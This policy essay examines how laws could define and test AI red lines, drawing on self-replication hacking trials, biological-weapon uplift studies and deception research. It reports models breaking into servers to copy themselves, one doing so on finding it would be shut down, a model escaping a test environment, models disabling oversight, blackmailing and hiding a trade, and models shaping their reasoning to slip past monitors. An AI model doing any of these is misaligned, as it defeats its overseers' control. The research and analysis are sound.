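In May 2026, the non-profit Palisade Research combined breaking into a computer and copying a model onto it in a single test. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, told each model to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, install a model there and start it. A run succeeded if the installed model answered questions. The table gives results for eight of the ten models they tested.

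| Model | Successes when the model did not refuse | Rate without refusals | Rate over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0 of 85 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
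| Qwen3.5-122B (open weights) | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open weights) | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |

Claude's success rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months. The newest of these closed models dates from March 2026, so the figures are best read as a minimum for what later models can do. In another demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one machine to three others, on three continents, in under three hours. A person gave it one instruction at the start and did nothing more.

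Air and colleagues acknowledge that the targets were easy. Each server had one simple flaw, no further defences, and login details stored where a successful intruder could find them. The researchers also told the model which server to attack. An outside expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* compared such environments to "soft jelly". Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals automating known techniques than about an AI spreading by itself.

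Clark (2026) describes a more recent study in *Import AI 467* that measured the success rate at each stage. The agent found a weakness about 80% of the time, exploited it in about 53% of those cases, and replicated in 88% of the cases where the exploit worked, for an overall success rate of about 37%. But the researchers had supplied ready-made tools for the replication stage, so the 88% reflects the model and the tools together and is weak evidence of how the model would do without them.

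### How the verdict depends on the definition

Each of these studies tested something that a legislator might reasonably call self-replication, and they support different verdicts.

| What counts as replication | Source of the definition | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A separate running copy on a machine the system can already use | Pan and colleagues | Crossed in 2024 by two open models |
| A running copy of a model on a machine the system must first break into | Air and colleagues | Crossed by 2026, on weak targets |
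| Success at every component skill | RepliBench | Not crossed by the seven models tested in 2025 |
| Copying, plus earning money, buying computing power and self-improvement | METR | Not crossed by Pan's systems; Air and colleagues did not test it |

Even the word "itself" is hard to apply. In Palisade's test, the Qwen models copied themselves, but the Claude and GPT models, which run on their developers' computers, had no access to their own weights and installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B instead. Opus 4.6 therefore got the highest score on a self-replication test without copying itself. The IDAIS statement also includes creating a new system of "similar or greater ability", but that wording would not cover this case either, because Qwen3.5-122B was far worse than Opus 4.6 at the same task.

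The IDAIS line also applies only to copying without "explicit human approval and help". The open models needed no help once they had started. Whether they acted without approval is debatable, because a researcher had told them to copy themselves in the trials behind these success rates. But in their follow-up, Pan and colleagues report cases in which a system working on an unrelated task copied itself without explicit instructions, after it found signs that people planned to shut it down. A drafter who wants to forbid the ability should leave approval out of the definition, because approval depends on what people have authorised, which no test of skill can measure.

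### The parts that matter for harm

A copy on a laboratory computer does no damage, and its owner can switch it off. How much danger the other parts of replication add depends on the model and who is using it. For a closed model, the critical part is obtaining the weights, because the developer can no longer withdraw the model or enforce its safeguards once a copy is running elsewhere. Air and colleagues note that Claude Mythos Preview broke out of a test environment but did not transfer its weights. For an open model, obtaining the weights is trivial because they are publicly available.

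The abilities to earn money and rent computers matter most when a system acts alone. A criminal gang releasing a self-spreading program could pay for the first machines itself, so it would not need a model that can pass a bank's identity check. A drafter worried about gangs should therefore leave earning money out of the definition, but one worried about a system escaping human control has good reason to include it.

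Persistence matters in both cases because the population grows only if each copy makes, on average, more than one new copy before somebody shuts it down. Suppose each copy finds two suitable machines in that time and succeeds on 40% of them. It then makes 0.8 new copies on average, and the population dies out. If it succeeds on 80%, it makes 1.6, and the tenth generation has about 110 copies. But if defenders work faster and each copy finds only one machine, the average falls back to 0.8, even though the model is as capable as before. Whether the population grows depends on the success rate multiplied by the number of targets, and Palisade measured only the success rate. Its researchers think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is finding machines that are reachable, poorly defended and powerful enough to run a model.

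The evidence so far therefore supports the narrow conclusion that several models can copy a model onto a weakly defended machine. There is much less evidence that models can take a powerful model from a secure developer or survive attempts to remove them, which are the abilities that would turn this into a catastrophe.

### How measurements go wrong

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. The usual sign is a success rate that keeps rising as testers add time, attempts or better tools. In Palisade's runs, open models that failed after getting into the server usually did so because they ran out of working memory or time, which better software might fix. Palisade had not tuned its software to any of these models. Testers can keep adding effort until the rate levels off, but that only shows the limit of the methods they have thought of.

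Small samples make the problem worse. In the Fudan follow-up, a model could fail ten trials before the researchers moved on. A model that fails all ten could still have a true success rate as high as 26% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). GPT-5.1 failed 85 times in Palisade's test, which lowers the limit to 3.5%, but only for the set-up Palisade used. GPT-5.1 might do better with other tools, and repeating the trials with the same tools wouldn't reveal that.

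A test is saturated when strong models all score near the maximum, so it can no longer tell them apart. All three Claude models in Palisade's test gained full control of the server in 97% to 100% of the runs they did not refuse. If the test had stopped there, Opus 4 would have looked as capable as Opus 4.6, even though their success rates on the whole task were 6% and 81%. The whole task, however, can be too hard to show early progress. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 both scored zero on it and GPT-5.4 then scored 33%, so anyone who followed only the final result would have had no warning. A regulator therefore needs scores for the separate stages to notice a capability developing, as well as scores for the whole task to judge whether a model has it.

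Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. This can appear as a gap between test results and ordinary use. It can also be more open, as when models in RepliBench noticed that their environment was simulated and refused to continue.

The hardest error to correct comes from the developer's own response to the test. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. This observation, now called Goodhart's law, applies strongly to a prohibition, because a developer that fails the test loses the product. A well-known case of a company gaming a test is Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

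An AI developer could get a similar result by training its model to fail the test or, without any deliberate fraud, by putting little effort into eliciting the capability. One sign of this would be a model that does much worse on the official tasks than on new ones requiring the same skills. Another would be results across the industry that bunch just under the legal limit. Drafters can reduce the problem by publishing the definition of the capability and the passing mark while keeping the tasks secret and replacing them often. This would give developers fair notice of what the law forbids without revealing the exact tasks they could train a model to fail.

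### Choices for the drafter

A drafter must first decide which system the tester should examine. Ziosi and colleagues note that a frontier system's capabilities depend on its prompts, its tools and the other software it works with. Harding and Sharadin treat such additions as background conditions, but say it makes sense to count them as part of the model if they stay the same in every evaluation. A law could follow the same principle. If customers can reach a model only through the developer's service, with fixed tools and filters, the tester could examine that whole service. If the developer publishes the weights, or they might be stolen, the tester should examine the model without its refusals and with the best tools available, because anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals and add the tools.

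The law should also set a minimum for the testers' effort, including the number of attempts, the time and money for each, and whether testers may train the model further on the task. Otherwise a developer could get a better result by testing less thoroughly. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that the safety policies of 12 companies often set limits using words such as "severe", with no measurable condition, so a drafter could copy little from them. Anthropic and OpenAI have also stopped using replication as a trigger for safeguards or a condition of release, according to Air and colleagues.

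The developer knows its model best and can usually elicit the most from it, but under a prohibition it has a strong incentive not to. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend independent auditors who have access to confidential information, choose their own measures, and do not depend on the company's goodwill. They describe four levels of assurance and consider the top two not yet feasible. An auditor can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. A criminal ban that assumes certainty about what a developer has built therefore assumes more than the available methods can establish.

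Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, as the model or the software around it changes. They propose that conclusions lapse automatically when their assumptions stop being true. This works if the developer can withdraw the model. But nobody can recall published weights, so a test made before their release has to allow for tools that do not exist yet. One way is to add a safety margin by setting the legal limit well below the level that would cause concern.

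The last choice is how to treat a model when it is uncertain whether it has crossed the threshold. Suppose that a law forbids any model with a success rate above 25% on Palisade's test. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of the 36 runs that it did not refuse, or 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 51%. Because that interval includes 25%, the model is legal if the regulator has to prove that the rate is above 25%, and forbidden if the developer has to prove that it is below 25%. If refusals count as failures, the rate is 12 of 82, with an interval of roughly 8% to 24%, and the developer can prove that the rate is below 25%.

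Harding and Sharadin's analysis supports excluding refusals, since a model that refuses is not trying. They add that the evidence weakens as testers discard more runs, and here more than half are discarded. They also note that for some harmful capabilities a single success may be concerning. Opus 4 would meet that standard, though it succeeded only twice in 36 runs. The standard is less extreme than it sounds if a system can keep trying unnoticed, because a 6% chance per attempt becomes about 70% over 20 independent attempts. If the first failure would alert the defenders, it makes sense to require a much higher success rate.

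## Testing whether the capability changes outcomes: the case of biological weapons knowledge

Even if a model knows how to make a biological weapon, a person has to turn its advice into a living pathogen. Even a perfect measurement of the model's knowledge therefore would not show how much more that person could achieve with its help. Researchers call the measured improvement in people's performance "uplift". The IDAIS red line on weapons depends on uplift because it covers only a substantial increase in people's abilities.

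The table orders the main kinds of evidence by how close each comes to a real attack. Forecasts come last because they concern the catastrophe itself, although, unlike the others, they rest on judgement rather than observation.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Exam-style questions | A model knows relevant facts | Whether those facts are hard to find elsewhere |
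| Troubleshooting tests | A model can work out why an experiment is failing | Whether a user would ask the right question and could carry out the answer |
| Studies of people planning with AI help | People produce better plans or answers with the model than without it | Whether the plans would work |
| Laboratory trials | People complete more real procedures with the model than without it | Whether they could obtain materials, join the steps together and cause an outbreak |
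| Expert forecasts | How informed people weigh everything above | Whether they are right |

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known troubleshooting test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Jasper Götting and colleagues published in April 2025. Virologists wrote and reviewed its 279 questions about laboratory methods and failing experiments. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives a newer model's results on part of the test, notes that 172 of the questions require images and that the test excludes explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists several statements, and a respondent scores only by selecting all the true ones and no false ones.

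Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% and outscored 94% of the virologists. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

The all-or-nothing marking exaggerates the gap between the model and the virologists. Suppose every question has six statements, and a respondent judges each one independently and with the same accuracy. The virologists' score of 22.1% then means they got about 78% of the statements right (0.778^6 ≈ 0.22), and the model's 58% means it got about 91% right. The model is still clearly better, but the virologists know far more than one would conclude from a score of 22%.

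Small score differences between strong models mean very little on this test. When Anthropic updated its testing software in 2026, Claude Mythos 5's score rose from 56% to 59% and Claude Opus 5's fell from 59% to 55%. A legal limit of 57% would have covered only Opus 5 under the old software and only Mythos 5 under the new. Anthropic treats a score as notable once it reaches the experts' average. In 2025, o3 had already scored nearly twice that average, so reaching it no longer distinguishes frontier models from one another.

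A high score shows that anyone with access to the model can get practical advice that used to require a specialist, but not what they would do with it. Some tests do not establish even that the model can give such advice. Anthropic plans to retire one in which models design genetic material to get past suppliers' safety checks, because the automatic marking can pass designs that would not work and fail designs that would.

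### People working with a model on a computer

Early studies found that language models did little to improve attack planning. Christopher Mouton and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, compared attack plans that teams drafted with and without a language model, and reported in 2024 that the plans did not differ significantly in viability. The models they used still refused some requests, which may have hidden part of the effect. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of research up to December 2024, described the field as immature and many of its studies as speculative.

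Anthropic got a different result in 2025 with newer models that would not refuse. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that the company gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte scored the plans. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) says the trials showed notable uplift. However, with groups this small, one or two unusually able people could change the result.

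Zhang and colleagues ran a broader study with 57 novices and eight sets of biology tasks, all done on a computer. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, alternating between tasks with and without language models. The other 47 had scientific and programming backgrounds, and typically did one long coding task, either with or without a model. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

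The multiplier applies to a low starting score. According to the blog post *Novice Uplift?*, accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17%, so the assisted novices still got most answers wrong. They nevertheless outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. Those experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not ask colleagues, so their scores are not the best that experts could do.

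The models working alone often outperformed the novices using them. The novices therefore missed some of the help available to them, because they asked poor questions or overruled good answers, and a better-trained user could get more out of the same model. Safeguards were not the main obstacle, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information.

Anthropic's exercises with biologists show the value of expertise more directly. Specialists who developed attack scenarios with Mythos 5.1 rated its uplift at a median of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. They judged most of the scenarios largely feasible. The company's own scientific fellows, who were not weapons specialists, produced plans that reviewers rated only marginally feasible. The model made serious numerical errors and gave overly optimistic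 assessments of its plans. Users who knew how to challenge it tended to catch its mistakes, while others carried them forward.

### A randomised trial in a laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) makes the point that good instructions do not guarantee a good result in biology, where an untrained person often lacks skill more than knowledge. It describes a pilot trial in which Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience tried a routine procedure on bacteria, some with an AI model and some with only the internet. Earlier laboratory studies like this one had at most ten participants.

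*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and AI models.

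Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks between June and August 2025. They worked on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. They taught participants only laboratory safety and, for four hours before the random assignment, how to use language models.

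The control group could use search engines, YouTube, textbooks and scientific databases, and could read online forums but not post on them. The researchers blocked language models, including the AI summaries in search results, and all messaging. The other group could use the same websites and the frontier models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced each one.

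The researchers' preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling genetic material and producing the virus. The table shows the results, with approximate intervals for cell growth calculated from the reported counts.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
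| Growing cells, everyone | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 1.25 (0.97–1.60) |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 1.28 (1.02–1.60) |
| All three core tasks, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.32 (0.69–2.35) |
| A typical task of this kind, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

The two groups did not differ significantly in the main outcome, and slightly fewer people finished all three tasks with AI than without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was significant when Hong and colleagues counted everyone. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the AI group was significantly better at growing cells. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main one, because it leaves people out after random assignment and is one of several that the researchers made.

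Because so few people finished the tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the data from all five in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the results. The model estimated a 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task, with an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. The AI group also got further into the procedures. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

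Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Those with AI found AI less useful in week 8 than in week 2, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

### What the null result leaves open

The trial did not detect uplift on the core tasks, but could easily have missed it. Only nine people finished all three tasks, so the interval for the main outcome is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters and with AI multiplying it by 2.6.

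The trial had low statistical power, meaning a low probability of detecting an effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the much lower rates they observed, they calculated a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. A trial of this size would miss even a tripling of the odds about a quarter of the time.

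The result is still useful evidence against large effects, such as models turning beginners into virologists. On the pooled estimate, mid-2025 models probably did not make novices more than 2.6 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. But this limit applies to one task at a time, and an attack has many steps whose probabilities of success multiply. The trial also skipped some steps, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and let people do the tasks separately.

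It is much weaker evidence about newer models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), a team from RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They looked at the task of assembling genetic material, where people first had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer. Sixty of the 77 people with AI got as far as requesting materials. The original analysis had counted 56 of them as choosing correctly because the right items were somewhere in their requests. Only 29 used a combination in their last attempt that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

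Of the 60 people, 31 had a plan that could not work, and 17 had a workable plan but failed in the laboratory. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as the 29 who did, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who found a workable plan may also have been more careful in the laboratory. But it suggests that better advice alone could have improved the result considerably. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle poorly written questions much better.

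The trial is also a poor guide to how the models would affect trained users, because Hong and colleagues deliberately excluded them. A biologist who needs help with one unfamiliar step already has most of the practical skill and can recognise a bad answer. The novices varied greatly in how they used the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Heavier use did not predict success at growing cells, so a better trial would need to teach participants to use the models well, not just encourage them to use the models more.

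The low success rate also doesn't prove that laboratory skill will keep protecting everyone. More than half of the control group learned to grow human cells with no teacher and no AI, though experts had expected the task to be difficult. Five people completed all three core tasks that way. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock and Mak of SecureBio (2026), argues that biosecurity professionals rely too much on people's inexperience. The control group's results also partly weaken the case against AI, because a model has less to add if some novices can succeed by themselves.

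### Forecasting an epidemic

No trial can measure how often an epidemic would follow, so researchers have asked people to estimate it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Both groups estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, under various assumptions about AI.

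| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the VCT | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row include protection against "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, and a legal requirement for DNA manufacturers to screen customers and orders. The 0.4% is therefore an improvement on the 1.25% in the row above. The experts did not estimate how much safeguards would reduce the 1.5%.

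The experts assigned a higher risk to passing a test about viruses than to making a virus, even though doing so is much closer to causing an epidemic. The full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, reports the same 1.5% estimate for several capabilities, so respondents may have been expressing general alarm about capable AI more than a view about each capability. The VCT question also specified that models would reach that level by early 2026, years before most respondents expected. Someone who learned that would reasonably conclude that AI was advancing faster in other ways too. The increase from 0.3% to 1.5% is therefore not a reliable estimate of the effect of the knowledge that the VCT measures.

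Most respondents expected models to match the top virologists after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that o3 had done so by April 2025, while the researchers were still analysing the answers. A later survey could therefore show whether forecasters would adopt the higher figure once the capability existed. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and experts after August 2025, before they knew the results of the Active Site trial. Their median for a similar outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%. The two groups were different, and the second survey used a slightly broader definition of the harm, which should have raised the figure. Even so, there was no sign of the fivefold increase that the first group had forecast if models reached this level.

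Parry and colleagues also asked their respondents to predict the trial's results. The median forecast was that 12% of the control group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%. After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

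The forecasts connect laboratory uplift to catastrophe, but only loosely. When respondents imagined a later trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the control group succeeded, their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold gain in laboratory success thus roughly doubled the estimated risk. The estimate may have risen less than the success rate partly because it covered accidents as well as attacks, and many accidents would involve professionals who don't need AI help.

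Ten years without such an epidemic would do little to show which estimate is right. The chance of that happening is 97% if the true yearly risk is 0.3%, and still 86% if the risk is 1.5%.

### Deciding without proof

Companies have had to choose safeguards while this was uncertain. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under "AI Safety Level 3", stricter protections for models that could substantially help people with a basic scientific education obtain or use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) explains that the company could not rule out that Opus 4 could give such help. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said in a news report reposted by Longterm Wiki that the company's modelling suggested a novice might be able to synthesise something like COVID with the model's help. The laboratory trial that began in June 2025 gave some participants the same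 model and found no significant increase in completion of the core tasks.

OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and carry out tasks. It classified the system as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In the system card, the safety document published with the product, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the system had reached this level and called the classification precautionary. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* cites a 2026 report that several developers had added restrictions for the same reason.

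Anthropic now uses two capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind of weapon. The company finds it hard to say whether its models pass CB-1, but treats them as if they do. It therefore filters conversations, controls exemptions from the filters and protects the models' weights from theft. It judges the remaining catastrophic risk to be low but not negligible.

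The decision on CB-2 has been closer. In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed this threshold, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and said that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic reached the same conclusion on Mythos 5.1, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would notice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that several of these weaknesses had not improved. Mythos 5.2, released in November, did not cross the threshold either.

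The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the November decision but asked what result would have led to a different one. Experts had given no plan more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Yet graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Without a published cutoff, outsiders cannot tell whether a further increase would matter. The wording of the threshold has also changed. The earlier version concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record kept by the policy-tracking company ConductAtlas. Anthropic describes the new wording as a clarification, but Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that it covers only whether a model replaces scarce experts, not other ways the model could help.

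A prohibition would make these disputes much harder to leave unresolved. Anthropic can leave the CB-1 question unanswered because it has already applied the safeguards, so the answer would not change what it does. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company offers the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5.2, with biology restrictions, and to vetted organisations as Mythos 5.2. Under a red line at CB-1, a regulator would have to decide whether anyone, including researchers using the model for medicine, could have it at all.

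But a law that allows dangerous capabilities behind safeguards needs someone to check that the safeguards are working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological filters did not run on its contractors' traffic for eleven months from May 2025. Some people do seek the help that the filters block. According to WDBO, between December 2025 and August 2026 the company found people trying to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons.

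### Scores that run ahead and trials that lag behind

Good evidence from 2025 supports the view that test scores overstate the danger. Models had beaten most virologists on the VCT, yet novices using similar models did no better at the core laboratory tasks than novices without them. Specialists write the VCT's questions in technical language and include the relevant facts, whereas a novice has to notice what went wrong and describe it. The test also doesn't measure whether someone has the equipment, patience and manual skill to use an answer. A prohibition based on a VCT score would have applied to o3, although evidence now suggests that o3 gave novices modest help at most.

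The argument against relying on trials is that they measure models that are already out of date. METR (2026) reports that the Active Site trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. By the time Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5, which no participant had used. Developers can run an automated test on every new model, and they have begun to write tests closer to real research. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which OpenAI's models predict the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments, which they cannot have memorised. If regulators waited for a positive laboratory trial before acting, people might already have had a dangerous model for a year.

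The forecasters expected models to take years longer to match top virologists than they did, and expected such models to help novices in the laboratory far more than they did. People who know the field well had therefore assumed a closer connection between knowledge and practical success than the trial found. This counts against using a knowledge score as a red line, but much less against using one to trigger temporary safeguards and a laboratory trial.

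The connection may also have become closer since 2025, because the models' advice has improved and bad advice was one of the things that held novices back. Repeating the trial with current models would show how much closer it is. After seeing the first results, the forecasters expected only 7% of the AI group to finish the core tasks in a 2026 repeat. A rate near 25% would be strong evidence that the forecasters had again underestimated the models and that the knowledge tests had become a better proxy for what people can do.

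## Separating what a system can do from what it is likely to do: the case of deception

The novices in the laboratory trial were all trying to finish their tasks because the researchers had asked them to. Similarly, testers who measure a model's capability tell it to do the thing they are measuring, so they learn little about its propensity, which is how often it does that thing in given circumstances. A system that can do something terrible might almost never do it, or might do it whenever a task gets difficult.

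### Opportunities, attempts and successes

The number of attempts in the earlier formula for a path to harm is itself the product of two things, which gives:

Expected harmful events = opportunities × attempts per opportunity × chance that an attempt succeeds

An opportunity is an occasion when the system or its user has the access, tools and permissions to do the harm. Capability determines only how often attempts succeed. Suppose two models each succeed in half of their attempts, but one attempts the harm once in a million opportunities and the other once in a thousand. Over a million opportunities, the first succeeds 0.5 times on average and the second 500 times. A capability test would give them the same score. Even if both models succeeded at every attempt, the totals would only double, to 1 and 1,000.

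The number of times a model tries to deceive depends as much on how many opportunities it gets as on how often it takes them. If a new model attempts deception a third as often per opportunity as the old one, but customers give it five times as many opportunities, the number of attempts rises by two-thirds.

The factors also affect one another. Customers trust more capable models with longer tasks and wider access, which creates opportunities, and a more capable model can find harmful shortcuts that a weaker one would miss. But a model with no chance of success does no harm however often it tries. METR relied on this point when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It concentrated on capability because it thought the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over current models was limited mainly by what those models could do. It expected alignment, meaning whether a model pursues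 what its developers intend, to matter more as capabilities improve. The formula supports that expectation. Once the chance of success is close to 1, further improvement in the skill adds almost nothing to the risk, which then depends on how often the model has an opportunity and how often it acts on it.

### Who supplies the intent

The three factors mean different things when a person misuses a model and when a system acts on its own.

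| Factor | A person misuses the model | The system acts on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities | Occasions when someone with a harmful aim has access | Occasions when its tools and permissions would let it do harm |
| Attempts per opportunity | How often the person tries and the model complies | How often it starts a harmful act that nobody requested |
| Chance of success | How well the person and the model do together | How well the system does alone against the defences |

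Capability is usually a better proxy for harm from misuse than for harm a system starts on its own. Among a very large number of users, some will want to hurt people, and they will use the system to try unless the model refuses or the developer keeps them out. When a system acts alone, no user supplies the harmful intent, so two equally capable systems could differ a thousandfold in how often they start something harmful, as in the example above.

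Some attacks are only partly instructed. A person might tell an agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task) to break into one computer, and the agent might break into a different one. The person asked for that kind of act but did not choose the target. A law against systems that attack "without human instruction" might miss this case, while a law against systems that exceed what their users authorised would cover it.

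### Why the ability to deceive is a poor trigger

The Sanders–Casar bill, as Roll Call describes it, would ban systems with the capacity to deceive humans. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) defines deception as one agent's attempt to mislead another with untrue information, and cites good evidence that models will do this when told to. Any model that can write a swindler's lines in a novel or bluff in a card game has that capacity. Nobody proposed banning Pluribus, a program built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook that beat professional poker players in 2019.

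A ban on the ability to deceive would cover nearly every general-purpose language model. A developer could hardly train the ability out, because a model that can recognise a convincing lie already has much of what it needs to write one. People fear a model that deceives those who rely on it when they haven't asked for it, and the ability is almost no help in predicting which models will do that.

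The IDAIS line on deception is narrower. It covers only systems that can consistently mislead designers or regulators about the other red lines, so it leaves out fiction and bluffing at cards. But a system that fully met this description would also mislead testers, so they would tend to catch only systems that fell short of it. Testers could instead instruct a model to hide a particular ability and see whether a separate team that doesn't know about the instruction can find it. This would measure the model's skill at deception without waiting for it to deceive unprompted.

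Testers already measure one part of this skill. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. A model that could shape its reasoning at will could hide those signs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports how often models obeyed instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), GPT-5.6 Sol obeyed 1.3% of the time and GPT-5.5 obeyed 0.4% of the time. Avoiding a word is much easier than concealing a plan, so this score is also a proxy. It is still a better candidate for a trigger than deception in general, because current models score low on it and a threshold could separate them from more worrying ones.

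### What the early tests of scheming showed

Researchers began testing propensity directly by looking for "scheming", in which a system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. In one early experiment, a model managing a simulated share portfolio received an insider tip while under pressure to make money. It sometimes traded on the tip and hid the reason from its manager. In later tests, researchers told models to achieve a goal at all costs, then revealed that the models' developers wanted something else. Some models disabled an oversight mechanism. In another test, a model blackmailed a fictional employee over an affair.

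Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Those projects produced exciting anecdotes until Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the signs. They argued that the scheming literature had similar faults: it relied on anecdotes, often lacked control conditions, had no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and described the results in exaggerated terms.

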